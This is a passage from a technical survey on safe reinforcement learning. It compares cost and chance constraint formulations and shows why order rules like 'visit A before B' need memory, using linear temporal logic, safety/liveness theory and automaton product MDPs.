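| 3 | Joint chance constraint | Pr(sₕ ∈ U for some h) ≤ ξ | The probability of any unsafe step in an episode is at most ξ |
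| 4 | Expected cost at each step | E[c(sₕ, aₕ)] ≤ ξₕ for every h | At each step, the average cost over episodes is within that step's limit |
| 5 | Almost sure cumulative cost | Pr(Σ γʰ c(sₕ, aₕ) ≤ ξ) = 1 | The discounted total is within the limit in every episode, with probability 1 |
| 6 | Almost sure cost at each step, fixed limit | Pr(c(sₕ, aₕ) ≤ ξ) = 1 for every h | Every step is within the same limit, with probability 1 |
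| 7 | Almost sure cost at each step, changing limit | Pr(c(sₕ, aₕ) ≤ ξₕ) = 1 for every h | As in 6, but the limit may change, like the speed limit along a road |

The second formulation's name is misleading, because the formulation allows some visits to unsafe states. Elsewhere, "state constraint" means a strict ban on such visits, which corresponds here to formulation 6 with a cost of 1 in unsafe states and a limit of 0.

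Formulation 2 is a special case of formulation 1. Wachi, Shen and Sui also show that formulation 1 can be rewritten as 4, and 5 as 7, using a variable that records the remaining budget. Gu and colleagues add a softer version of formulation 5, in which the total has to stay within the limit only with some chosen probability. The almost sure formulations usually make an agent safer but reduce its reward.

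All seven formulations assign a cost or test safety one step at a time. They differ in whether they add up the results, average them over episodes or require every step to pass.

### Expected counts and the probability of a violation

People who ask whether a robot is safe often want to know the probability that something will go wrong, which formulation 3 constrains. Wachi, Shen and Sui describe this constraint as hard to handle directly, and researchers often replace it with a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps.

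The link between the two is the union bound. Let N be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. Since N is a whole number, 1(N ≥ 1) is never larger than N: both are 0 in a safe episode, and in any other episode the first is 1 and the second at least 1. Taking averages over episodes gives

Pr(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N].

A policy with an expected count of at most 0.05 therefore has at most a 5% chance of any violation. The converse fails, because

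E[N] = Pr(N ≥ 1) × (average number of unsafe steps in the episodes that have any).

Suppose one policy takes ten unsafe steps in 10% of episodes and none in the others, while a second policy takes one unsafe step in every episode. The expected count is 1 for both, so a limit of 1 on the expected count allows both, even though the probability of at least one unsafe step is 0.1 for the first policy and 1 for the second. Lowering the limit to 0.1 ensures that at most 10% of episodes contain an unsafe step, but it also excludes the first policy, which already met that standard. The two policies may well be equally bad if an unsafe step is a minute of excessive noise, but if it is a collision, the second policy has one in every episode.

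Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, wanted an agent to stay in a safe set with high probability. They saw no straightforward way to optimise a policy under that constraint, so they replaced it with a cumulative constraint whose gradients can be estimated by standard methods. Mestres and colleagues work out what this replacement guarantees when there is discounting. In an episode of T + 1 steps, they assign a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe one, and require the expected total to be at most 0. Without discounting, this means E[N] ≤ δ, where N is the number of unsafe steps, so by the union bound the probability of a violation is at most δ.

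With a discount factor below 1, late violations count for less, and the guarantee weakens to

Pr(N ≥ 1) ≤ δκ, where κ is the average of 1, γ⁻¹, γ⁻², …, γ⁻ᵀ.

For 100 steps and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed limit rises from 5% to about 8.6% at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9, δκ is far above 1, so it no longer limits the probability. Mestres and colleagues still found that a discount factor below 1 worked better in their experiments. Dividing the allowance δ/(T + 1) by κ restores the original guarantee but makes the constraint more conservative. In either case, the cumulative limit is sufficient for the probabilistic one but not equivalent to it.

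The replacement is also no longer the only option. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies a primal-dual method directly to the probability of a violation. Mestres and colleagues give a gradient formula for any bounded function of the whole trajectory, including one that equals 1 if the robot enters B before A. This removes one reason to prefer sums, but a memoryless policy still can't follow the rule reliably. If the three-cell robot goes left from S with probability q and right otherwise, its chance of completing the mission in three moves is at most q(1 − q), and so at most 25%.

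A policy can also keep its average cost within budget and still produce bursts of unsafe actions, as Tomashevskiy (2026) points out in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*. The paper's method turns the unused part of the budget into a limit for the next action and replaces actions that exceed it. In four simulated driving tasks, the average collision rate was 0.7% with this method, compared with 8.2% for an agent that had no cost limit. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much better the method is than training with a cumulative constraint.

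### Two tours with the same cost

None of this helps with the order of visits. In the three-cell example, S-A-S-B and S-B-S-A have equal undiscounted costs when each cell has a fixed cost. The closed tours S-A-S-B-S and S-B-S-A-S have equal undiscounted costs even if the designer sets a separate cost for each state-action pair. In the first tour, the robot goes left from S, right from A, right from S and left from B. The second tour uses the same four state-action pairs in a different order.

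The final return to S matters because, if the robot stopped at its second destination, the designer could assign a cost to leaving B, which happens in S-B-S-A but not in S-A-S-B. On the closed tours, the robot leaves B either way, so this cost no longer distinguishes them.

Discounting gives the order of visits some influence on the total cost, since the same cost weighs less when it comes later. But the obvious choice, a cost of 1 for each step in B and 0 elsewhere, doesn't enforce visiting A before B. At γ = 0.9, the correct tour S-A-S-B-S has a total cost of 0.9³ = 0.729. A robot that waits at S and first enters B at step 4, without having visited A, has a total cost of only 0.9⁴ = 0.656, so any limit that allows the correct tour also allows this violation.

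Allowing negative costs looks more promising. Suppose each step in A costs −1, each step in B costs +1 and each step in S costs 0, and the discounted total must be at most 0. The tour S-A-S-B-S has a total of −γ + γ³, which is negative, and S-B-S-A-S has a total of γ − γ³, which is positive. The constraint therefore allows the right tour and forbids the wrong one for any γ between 0 and 1.

Repeated visits can upset this. The next table covers robots that make three trips from S, each to A or B and straight back.

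| Destinations in order | Keeps the rule? | Total at γ = 0.9 | Total at γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B | yes | −1.04 | −0.87 |
| A, B, B | yes | +0.42 | −0.19 |
| B, A, A | no | −0.42 | +0.19 |
| B, B, A | no | +1.04 | +0.87 |

At γ = 0.9 the constraint forbids A, B, B, which is correct, and allows B, A, A, which is wrong. No other choice of costs would repair this. Write a for the discounted cost of one trip to A and back, counted from its start, and b for the cost of a trip to B. The second trip counts 0.81 times as much as the first, and the third 0.656 times as much. To allow A, A, B and forbid B, B, A, the designer needs

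1.81a + 0.656b < 1.81b + 0.656a,

which means a < b. To allow A, B, B and forbid B, A, A, the designer needs

a + 1.466b < b + 1.466a,

which means b < a. Both cannot be true.

At γ = 0.7 the signed costs classify all four correctly. If each trip takes two steps, with no waiting at A or B, the visits after the first have a combined weight of at most γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + … relative to the first. This sum is below 1 when γ² < 1/2, or γ below about 0.707, so the first destination fixes the sign of the total, however many trips follow. If the robot may also wait at A or B, the condition becomes γ + γ² < 1, or γ below about 0.618.

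So costs on single steps can sometimes express an order. With a low enough discount factor and the right costs, they can forbid entering B before A. They don't make the robot finish the mission, because a robot that stays at S forever has a total cost of 0. The method is also fragile. At γ = 0.7, a robot that waits forty steps and then enters B incurs a discounted cost of less than a millionth, which is too small to distinguish from the learner's estimation errors. And if the reward has a different discount factor from the cost, the identity that lets an agent train on r − λc no longer holds.

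This exception concerns single trajectories. A limit on expected cost averages over trajectories, so it can still miss violations at any discount factor. A robot that visits A, B, A, B and so on forever always keeps the rule. A memoryless robot that goes left with probability 1/(1 + γ²) each time it is at S, and right otherwise, has the same occupation measure and therefore the same expected discounted cost under every cost function. But the memoryless robot goes to B first in 45% of runs at γ = 0.9, and in 33% at γ = 0.7. No limit on expected cost can allow the first robot and forbid the second. A limit on the total cost in every episode, as in formulation 5, can do so at γ = 0.7.

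### Preferences that no reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, ask more generally which tasks a designer can convey through rewards. They consider Markov rewards, the standard kind, which do not depend on earlier steps. A task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each type, they prove that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward function captures.

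Their example for trajectories has two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. The agent acts once in each state, and the designer wants it to use each action exactly once. The good trajectories are

(s₀, a₁), (s₁, a₂) and (s₀, a₂), (s₁, a₁),

and the bad ones are

(s₀, a₁), (s₁, a₁) and (s₀, a₂), (s₁, a₂).

No reward gives both good trajectories a higher return than both bad ones. Between them, the two good trajectories contain each action once in s₀ and once in s₁, and so do the two bad ones. The two pairs therefore have the same total return, whatever the rewards and the discount factor. If both good trajectories had a higher return than both bad ones, the good pair's total would be higher. For the same reason, no cost limit can allow both good trajectories and forbid both bad ones.

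All four trajectories in the theorem's example visit the states in the same order, and the combination of actions makes a trajectory good or bad. The example therefore doesn't prove that rules about the order of visits can't be expressed, and the signed costs at γ = 0.7 show that a simple one can be. In both cases, the value of a later choice depends on an earlier one, but a Markov reward has to score the later choice the same way each time.

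In another example from Abel and colleagues, a robot on a grid can choose any of four directions but must always move in that direction. A reward that makes both "always left" and "always up" optimal has to make both actions optimal in every cell, so a robot that goes left in some cells and up in others does just as well. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* uses this mixing property to explain the same case.

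Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small random environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether a reward function could express each set. In nearly all the settings, some sets could not be expressed, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. For a known finite environment, a linear program can find a suitable reward function or establish that none exists, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. For trajectories, however, the input is a list of comparisons between them, which can be very long when the task lasts many steps.

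These results assume that the environment's states are fixed. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulties arise because the reward is not allowed to depend on history. They leave history-dependent rewards to later work, and ask whether using them would also require changing the state space.

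## Safety as a property of the whole trajectory

Rules that depend on history are routine in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. Researchers in this field judge a program by its executions, which they treat as infinite sequences of states. If a program stops, they repeat its last state forever. For example, the three-cell trajectory S, A, S, B becomes S, A, S, B, B, B, … when the robot stays at B. A property is any set of such infinite sequences, and a program has the property if every sequence it can produce belongs to the set.

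### Safety, liveness and invariants

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides the correctness of programs with several simultaneous processes into two kinds of property. A safety property requires that something, whether dangerous or not, does not happen, for instance that the program does not stop with a wrong answer. A liveness property requires that something does happen, for instance that the program stops.

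Lamport used invariants to prove safety. An invariant is a statement about the current state that is true throughout the execution. The proof uses the same step-by-step induction that shows that a car stays inside its safe set.

In Lamport's first example, one process puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them, and another process takes them out. The second process must never take out a message before the first has put it in, which is a rule about order. Lamport adds two fictitious variables that count the messages put in and the messages taken out, and proves that their difference n always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b. With the counters included in the state, the rule about order becomes an invariant.

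Alpern and Schneider defined both kinds of property exactly in *Defining Liveness* (1985). Let P be a property, α a finite sequence of states and β an infinite one, and let αβ be α followed by β.

- P is a safety property if every sequence outside P has a finite beginning α such that αβ is outside P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if for every finite α there is some β such that αβ is in P.

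A bad prefix is the beginning of a trajectory that will violate the property no matter how it continues. Every violation of a safety property has a bad prefix, so it happens at an identifiable step, and a monitor with enough memory can report it. A liveness property has no bad prefixes, so a monitor can never report a violation.

An invariant is a safety property whose violations show in a single state, while violations of other safety properties may depend on earlier states too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a water tank with a valve. "The level never falls below 1 litre" is an invariant, because a single reading can reveal a violation. "Whenever the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds" is a safety property but not an invariant, because a closed valve breaks the rule only if it opened less than three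 seconds ago. The paper notes that the usual aim of safe exploration, never to visit an undesirable state, is technically an invariant. Its own method accepts a wider class of safety properties.

### Two requirements in one mission

The instruction to visit A and then B combines two requirements.

The rule that the robot must not enter B before A is a safety property, with bad prefixes such as S, B and S, S, B. It is not an invariant of the three-cell model, because the robot may be in B after it has visited A, as in S, A, S, B. Alpern and Schneider's examples of safety include a rule of this type, first-come-first-served, which a system violates by serving a request while an earlier one is still waiting.

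The other requirement is that the robot eventually visits A and, later, B. This is a liveness property because, however long the robot has waited, and even if it has already been to B, it can still go to A and then B.

The mission as a whole is neither a safety property nor a liveness property. It isn't a liveness property because the robot fails for good if it enters B too early. It isn't a safety property because a robot that waits at S forever fails, even though it could still succeed at every step.

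Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but a direct argument also works. Given a property P, let P′ be the set of sequences for which every finite beginning has a continuation in P. P′ is a safety property because any sequence outside it has a finite beginning with no continuation in P, and every sequence with that beginning is also outside P′. Let L be the set of sequences that are in P or outside P′. The intersection of P′ and L is P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If a beginning has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside P′ and therefore in L.

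For the three-cell mission, P′ is the rule "no B before A".

The way a designer splits a rule matters, because Alpern and Schneider also prove that any property is the intersection of two liveness properties (provided there are at least two states). For example, "no B before A" is equivalent to the following pair:

- Keep the rule, or end up staying in A forever.
- Keep the rule, or end up staying in B forever.

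However a run begins, the robot can still meet either requirement on its own. But it cannot end up in both places, so it can meet both requirements only by keeping the rule. If a designer monitored each requirement separately, neither monitor would ever give a warning, even when the robot had visibly broken the original rule.

Li and Belta (2019), in *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions*, make a related distinction between not satisfying a rule and violating it. An agent violates a rule when it enters a state from which it can never satisfy the rule. If the mission has no deadline, the eight three-move trajectories in which the three-cell robot merely runs out of moves neither satisfy nor violate it, because the robot could still complete the mission later.

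### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such rules. Its formulas combine labels such as A and B with the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or) and with operators that refer to later steps. A formula is true or false at a given position in a sequence, normally the first. The table shows whether five formulas are true on two trajectories, both of which end with the robot staying in B.

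| Formula | Meaning | S, A, S, B, B, … | S, B, S, A, S, B, B, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| X A ("next") | The robot is in A at the next step | true | false |
| F B ("eventually") | The robot is in B now or at some later step | true | true |
| G ¬B ("always") | The robot is outside B at every step | false | false |
| ¬B U A ("until") | The robot reaches A at some step and is outside B at every step before that | true | false |
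| F(A ∧ F B) | The robot reaches A at some step and B at that step or later | true | true |

X and U are enough to define the other two operators. F B is short for "true U B", and G ¬B is short for ¬F B. A state constraint has the form G ¬(bad), where "bad" describes a single state and contains no temporal operator.

A formula that looks right can permit the wrong order. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, take the example of a robot that must visit a kitchen and then an office. An expert might write F(kitchen ∧ F office), but a robot that enters the office first and returns to it after the kitchen also satisfies this formula. Menghi and colleagues correct it by adding (¬office) U kitchen. The three-cell mission then becomes

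F(A ∧ F B) ∧ (¬B U A).

The left half alone is the lax reading of the instruction, and the whole formula is the strict one.

The until operator itself combines safety and liveness, as Alpern and Schneider point out. ¬B U A forbids an early visit to B, but it also requires the robot to reach A eventually. To state only the prohibition, one can use the "weak until" operator W, which drops the requirement to reach A:

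¬B W A = (¬B U A) ∨ G ¬B.

A robot that waits at S forever satisfies ¬B W A but not ¬B U A. The mission is also equivalent to (¬B W A) ∧ F(A ∧ F B), where the first part is the safety property and the second, which requires the robot to reach A and then B, is the liveness property.

### What a deadline changes

A duty to prevent harm can be a liveness property. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes an agent that delivers packages across a bridge and must rescue people who fall into the water. If they drown after a while, a finite trajectory is enough to show that the agent failed to rescue them. In another version, people cannot get out by themselves but do not drown, so the agent must rescue them eventually, with no time limit. No finite sequence of states violates this duty, even if the agent keeps putting off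 the rescue, so Dargasz concludes that safety constraints alone cannot enforce it.

If the three-cell robot must finish within three moves, the eight trajectories that left the outcome open are failures too. More generally, with a deadline of T moves, the first T moves determine whether the robot has completed the mission. The whole rule, including the requirement to reach both places, is then a safety property.

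Failure may be certain before the deadline. If the robot has three moves in total and spends the first waiting at S, it can no longer succeed, because going to A, back to S and on to B takes three moves. But S, S isn't yet a bad prefix under Alpern and Schneider's definition, which considers every possible continuation, including S, S, A, B, even though the robot can't move directly from A to B. Only S, S, S is a bad prefix, since the one remaining step can't reach both A and B. A monitor that doesn't account for which moves the robot can make therefore reports the failure one step late. The same problem arose with the car that was still clear of the wall but could no longer stop.

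### No set of bad states expresses the order

For the three-cell robot, a state constraint is a set of forbidden cells. The robot starts at S, so S cannot be forbidden, which leaves four possible sets.

| Forbidden cells | S, A, S, B (right order) | S, B, S, A (wrong order) |
|---|---|---|
| None | allowed | allowed |
| A | forbidden | forbidden |
| B | forbidden | forbidden |
| A and B | forbidden | forbidden |

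None of them allows the right order and forbids the wrong one, because a state constraint depends only on which states occur in the trajectory, and both trajectories contain the same three. The same argument applies to any environment in which a trajectory that follows the rule and one that breaks it visit the same set of states.

Forbidding particular actions in particular cells doesn't help either, because the closed tours S-A-S-B-S and S-B-S-A-S use the same four state-action pairs.

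The proof assumes that the state includes only the robot's cell. If the state also included whether the robot had been to A, the designer could forbid every state in which the robot is in B but has not been to A. Lamport similarly turned a rule about messages into an invariant by adding counters.

### One bit of memory

Memory is also necessary for choosing actions. A memoryless robot with three moves can succeed at most 25% of the time because it makes its two choices at S independently. If it goes left with probability p and right otherwise, and always returns from A to S, it succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2. Waiting at S or A would only use up moves.

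With five moves, the robot can also succeed by going to A twice before it goes to B. This has probability p²(1 − p), so its total chance of success is

p(1 − p) + p²(1 − p) = p − p³.

The derivative 1 − 3p² is zero at p = 1/√3 ≈ 0.577, where the chance of success is about 0.385.

In general, with 2k + 1 moves the robot has time for up to k trips to A, and its chance of success is p(1 − pᵏ). This is largest when pᵏ = 1/(k + 1).

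| Moves allowed | Best probability of going left | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.385 |
| 21 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 101 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

With no deadline, the robot succeeds whenever its first trip is to A and it later goes to B. For any p below 1, this happens with probability p. A memoryless robot with unlimited time can therefore meet a requirement of 99%, though at p = 0.99 it makes 99 trips to A on average before it first goes to B. It can never reach 100%, because at p = 1 it never goes to B.

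A robot with one bit of memory always succeeds in three moves. The bit starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the robot enters A. At S, the robot goes left if the bit is 0 and right if it is 1.

A clock could replace the memory bit here, since the robot could follow the fixed plan "left, right, right". This works only because the robot's moves never fail. If the first move failed and left the robot at S, the plan's next move would take it right, into B, whereas a robot with the memory bit would try again to reach A.

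In some layouts, a memoryless policy is enough. If the cells stood in a row in the order S, A, B, the robot could always go right. If four cells formed a ring in the order S, A, C, B, it could always go clockwise, even though B is also next to S. If moves always succeed, a memoryless policy can complete the mission with certainty exactly when some route leads from the start through A to B without visiting any cell twice.

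If some route visits A and then reaches B without entering any cell twice, the policy needs only one action per cell. If no such route exists, any trajectory on which a memoryless policy completes the mission must enter some cell twice. Removing the loops from that trajectory leaves a shorter route to B that enters no cell twice and so misses A. Because the policy chooses its action in each cell without regard to the past, it sometimes takes this shorter route and fails. The original layout has no route that avoids repeating a cell, because the only way from A to B is back through S.

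### Robot missions in practice

Rules like this are common in robotics. Menghi and colleagues collected 245 mission requirements about movement from papers published at four major robotics venues between 2013 and 2017. They organised the recurring problems into a catalogue of 22 patterns, each with a formula. The table gives six of the patterns, written for places A and B and a condition p.

| Pattern | Formula | What the robot must do |
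|---|---|---|
| Visit | F A ∧ F B | Visit both places in any order |
| Sequenced visit | F(A ∧ F B) | Visit B after A, though it may also visit B earlier |
| Ordered visit | F(A ∧ F B) ∧ (¬B U A) | Visit B after A and not before |
| Patrolling | G F A ∧ G F B | Keep returning to both places |
| Global avoidance | G ¬A | Never enter A |
| Past avoidance | ¬B U p | Stay out of B until p has come true |

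Past avoidance becomes the order rule ¬B U A when p means "the robot is in A". Other patterns limit the number of visits, for example by letting a cleaning robot clean a room at most three times. Of the sixteen patterns for movement and avoidance, only global avoidance bans a fixed set of places. The rest depend on what the robot did earlier or must still do.

To test the catalogue, Menghi and colleagues took 1,251 mission specifications from robot development environments and research publications, and found that the patterns could produce 1,154 of them, or 92%. They also examined 441 requirements in ordinary language and found most ambiguous. The study is good evidence that engineers write missions that no list of bad places can express. It doesn't show how often order matters in robotics generally, because the researchers looked only for papers about movement, and the 92% covers all the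 patterns, not just those about order.

A formula may also fail to match the behaviour it is meant to describe. The catalogue's formula for sequenced patrolling, in which the robot should keep visiting A and B one after the other, is G F(A ∧ F B) for two places. On infinite sequences this is equivalent to ordinary patrolling, because if the robot keeps returning to both places, every visit to A has a later visit to B. To restrict the order, the designer needs the ordered version, which adds until conditions. The strict version also forbids a second visit to A before the next visit to B, but its formula counts each step in A as a visit, so a robot that waits there for an extra step violates it.

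### Time windows

LTL has no symbol for "within ten minutes". Vasile, Aksaray and Belta (2016), in *Time Window Temporal Logic*, therefore designed a logic for tasks with durations and deadlines. Besides the usual connectives, it has three operators:

- Hᵈ A ("hold"): the robot stays in A for d time units.
- [φ]^[a, b] ("within"): the robot satisfies φ between times a and b, counted from the start of the task.
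- φ₁ · φ₂ ("concatenation"): the robot satisfies φ₁ and then, starting at the next step, φ₂.

For example, [H²A]^[0, 10] means "service A for 2 time units before time 10". Every formula has a time bound, which is the longest time the robot may need to satisfy it. For the three-cell mission, one can write [A]^[0, 1] · [B]^[0, 1], where A on its own means a hold of length 0. The bound is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which is the number of moves the robot needs.

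Concatenation alone expresses only the lax order. If the first window is longer, as in [A]^[0, 3] · [B]^[0, 1], the trajectory S, B, S, A, S, B satisfies the formula even though the robot enters B before A. To get the strict order, the designer must also forbid entering B before A, for example by listing the possible arrival times at A and requiring the robot to stay out of B until then.

The logic also lets a designer measure lateness. Each deadline b becomes b + τ, where a positive τ allows the robot to finish late and a negative τ requires it to finish early. If the robot cannot meet the original deadlines, a planner can search for the smallest relaxation that makes the task possible.

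A prohibition can also apply for only part of a trajectory. One mission in *Decentralized Safe Reactive Planning under TWTL Specifications* (2020) forbids region C up to time 5 and then requires the robot to service A and B within set time windows. The robot may enter C after time 5, so the ban is an ordinary state constraint only if the state includes the time.

### Are time-bounded logics richer than LTL?

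Vasile and colleagues claim that LTL cannot describe tasks with explicit time constraints, and Aksaray and colleagues call bounded constraints "richer than LTL constraints". But both papers work in discrete time, where bounded constraints are not richer than LTL if "richer" means able to express more.

LTL can count steps with the next operator. As *A Metric for Linear Temporal Logic* (2018) explains, putting X in front of a formula adds 1 to the time index of every label in it. XXX A therefore means that the robot is in A at step 3, and "reach A within three steps" becomes

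A ∨ X A ∨ XX A ∨ XXX A.

The same method works for any rule with a fixed time bound. With finitely many labels, there are finitely many label sequences up to the bound, so one can describe each permitted sequence with next operators and join the descriptions with "or". Vasile and colleagues mention that model-checking tools translate bounded LTL into a fragment of ordinary LTL.

The reverse translation isn't always possible. Patrolling, G F A ∧ G F B, has no time bound, and neither does a rule that must hold for as long as the robot runs. One of the tasks that Vasile and colleagues consider beyond LTL is to follow every visit to A with service at B within 5 time units. If B needs only one step of service, the LTL formula is

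G(¬A ∨ B ∨ X B ∨ … ∨ XXXXX B).

An LTL formula can cover the operation of a robot that never stops, whereas a time-window formula covers only a limited stretch of it. LTL is therefore more expressive in discrete time.

Formulas in the bounded logics are shorter and easier to read than their LTL equivalents. Writing [H²A]^[0, 10] in LTL takes 27 mentions of A, three for each of nine possible starting times. With one step per second, "Visit A within 10 minutes" takes 600 next operators in LTL if the designer nests them efficiently and 180,300 if not. Vasile and colleagues also report that the complexity of translating their formulas into automata, the finite machines that track progress, doesn't depend on the length of the time windows.

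Longer formulas leave more room for mistakes. Vasile and colleagues compare their formula for servicing A and then B with a version in bounded LTL. Their formula requires the robot to wait at least 4 time units before it starts on B, but the bounded LTL version omits this condition.

The claim is more plausible in continuous time, where X can't be used to count steps because there is no next step. Even in discrete time, an LTL formula that counts steps depends on the length of each step, so a designer who halves that length has to rewrite the formula. The order rule, ¬B W A, doesn't need to count steps because it sets no limit on how long the robot takes.

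## Turning an order rule into a state rule by adding memory

Whether a rule concerns states or trajectories depends on what the state records, as Lamport's counters and the three-cell robot's single bit of memory illustrate. This suggests a way to reconcile the definitions of safety. If the state contains only the robot's cell, "No B before A" is a constraint on trajectories. It becomes a constraint on states when the state also records whether the robot has been to A.

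Enough memory can turn any safety property into a state rule. If the state contained the robot's whole history, the designer could forbid exactly those histories that are bad prefixes. But the three-cell robot has 17 possible histories after three moves and 8,119 after ten, so the agent would rarely meet the same state twice and could learn little from experience. In *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds*, Lenaers and van Otterlo (2021) describe a robotic waiter that must bring food only after the guests have ordered it and must later charge for what it delivered, and they point out that recording every event soon becomes infeasible. The designer therefore needs to know how little of the history the state must contain.

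### An automaton with three states

For many rules, a deterministic finite automaton can hold the necessary memory. It has a finite number of states, starts in one of them, and reads one set of labels at a time. Its current state and the labels it reads determine its next state. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a sequence if it is in one of them after reading the last set of labels.

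To monitor a safety property, the designer builds an automaton that accepts exactly the bad prefixes. Three states are enough for the rule "no B before A". The automaton is in "waiting" while the robot has been to neither place, "cleared" once the robot has reached A first, and "broken", the only accepting state, once the robot has entered B first.

| Current state | Next state after no label | After A | After B |
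|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | waiting | cleared | broken |
| Cleared | cleared | cleared | cleared |
| Broken | broken | broken | broken |

A safety property is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly its bad prefixes. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) notes that every safety property in LTL is regular, and that some regular safety properties can't be expressed in LTL. For example, no LTL formula can express the rule that the robot may be in B only if it has spent an even number of steps in A, but an automaton can check this rule by tracking whether the number of steps is odd or even.

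Other rules need more than a finite automaton. "Never deliver more parcels than you have collected" requires a count of the parcels on board, which may have no upper limit. But if the robot can carry at most b parcels, the count runs from 0 to b, as in Lamport's buffer, and a finite automaton is enough.

### The product with the three cells

Combining the automaton with the environment gives the product MDP, whose states are pairs (s, q) of an original state s and an automaton state q. The actions stay the same. If an action takes the robot from s to s′ with some probability, it takes the pair (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the same probability, where q′ is the automaton's next state after reading the labels of s′. The automaton also reads the labels of the starting cell, so a robot that starts in B has broken the rule before its first move.

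Three cells and three automaton states make nine pairs.

| Cell | Waiting | Cleared | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | unreachable | safe | unsafe |
| S | safe (start) | safe | unsafe |
| B | unreachable | safe | unsafe |

The robot can't reach (A, waiting) or (B, waiting), because the automaton leaves "waiting" as soon as the robot enters either place. Four of the seven reachable pairs are safe and three are unsafe.

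The trajectory S, A, S, B becomes (S, waiting), (A, cleared), (S, cleared), (B, cleared), which contains no unsafe state. The trajectory S, B, S, A becomes (S, waiting), (B, broken), (S, broken), (A, broken). No set of forbidden cells could separate these trajectories, but in the product the designer only has to forbid the pairs that contain "broken".

Deleting states also works now. The only way from a safe state to an unsafe one is to go right from (S, waiting), so the designer removes that action and keeps all the others. An agent can then explore at random without breaking the rule. It can also complete the mission with a memoryless policy on the product, going left at (S, waiting) and right at (A, cleared) and (S, cleared). This policy depends only on the current pair, but in terms of cells it still uses one bit of memory, which the automaton supplies.

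Goodall and Belardinelli warn that the product can contain doomed states, as the model of the braking car did. Suppose a one-way slope led from S down to B. A robot on the slope that has not been to A hasn't broken the rule yet, but it can no longer avoid breaking it. The pair (slope, waiting) is therefore doomed, while (slope, cleared) is harmless, even though the robot is in the same place.

### The probability of keeping the rule

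If the robot's moves are unreliable, the designer may accept a small probability of breaking the rule. Goodall and Belardinelli use the following equivalence for any regular safety property and any policy:

Pr(the trajectory keeps the rule) = 1 − Pr(the product reaches an unsafe state).

The proof has three steps:

1. The automaton is deterministic, so each trajectory in the original MDP corresponds to exactly one trajectory in the product. Removing the automaton states from the product trajectory gives the original one back.
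2. A trajectory breaks a safety property exactly when it has a bad prefix. The automaton accepts exactly the bad prefixes, so this happens exactly when the corresponding product trajectory reaches an unsafe state.
3. The automaton adds no randomness. Each transition in the product has the same probability as the original transition, so the trajectories that break the rule have the same total probability as the product trajectories that reach an unsafe state.

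Subtracting this probability from 1 gives the equation. If the policy uses the automaton's state, the corresponding policy in the original MDP has memory.

For example, suppose that a robot at S tries to go left until it reaches A. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, leaves the robot at S with probability 0.1, and makes it slip into B with probability 0.1. Let x be the probability of reaching an unsafe state from (S, waiting). The robot either slips at once or stays at S and faces the same situation again, so

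x = 0.1 + 0.1x,

which gives x = 1/9. The robot therefore keeps the rule with probability 8/9, or about 89%. In larger environments, the designer solves one such equation for each product state, and the computation takes time polynomial in the size of the product.

The product can also make expected cost equal the probability of a violation. The two differed earlier because one episode could contain many unsafe steps. Suppose the designer assigns a cost of 1 to the transition from "waiting" to "broken" and 0 to everything else. A trajectory can make this transition at most once, so the two quantities are equal without discounting. The order rule becomes an ordinary cost limit, and algorithms for constrained MDPs apply. Discounting would make late violations count for less, so Goodall and Belardinelli start discounting only once the agent has broken the rule.

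The same cost distinguishes the robot that alternates between visiting A and B from the memoryless robot built to match its occupation measure, because only the memoryless robot makes the costly transition.

The equivalence covers the prohibition "no B before A" but not the requirement to reach A and B eventually, because that requirement has no bad prefixes.

### A cost budget is also a memory

A limit on cumulative cost depends on history too, because the agent has to know how much it has already spent. In their survey of constraint formulations, Wachi and colleagues use a variable for the remaining budget, which they take from earlier work. Let ξ be the limit on the total cost of an episode, cₕ the cost at step h, and γ the discount factor. The remaining budget starts at η₀ = ξ and changes by

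ηₕ₊₁ = (ηₕ − cₕ)/γ.

Without discounting, the agent subtracts each cost from its budget. The table shows this for an agent with a limit of 3 and costs of 1, 0, 2 and 1.

| Step h | Budget before the step, ηₕ | Cost cₕ | Can the agent afford it? | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | yes | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | yes | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | no | 4 |

The total first exceeds the limit at the step where the cost first exceeds the remaining budget. With γ = 0.9, the budgets before the four steps are 3, 2.22, 2.47 and 0.52. The budget grows from 2.22 to 2.47 because the agent incurs no cost at that step and later costs count for less. The last cost exceeds the remaining 0.52, so the discounted total, 3.35, exceeds the limit of 3.

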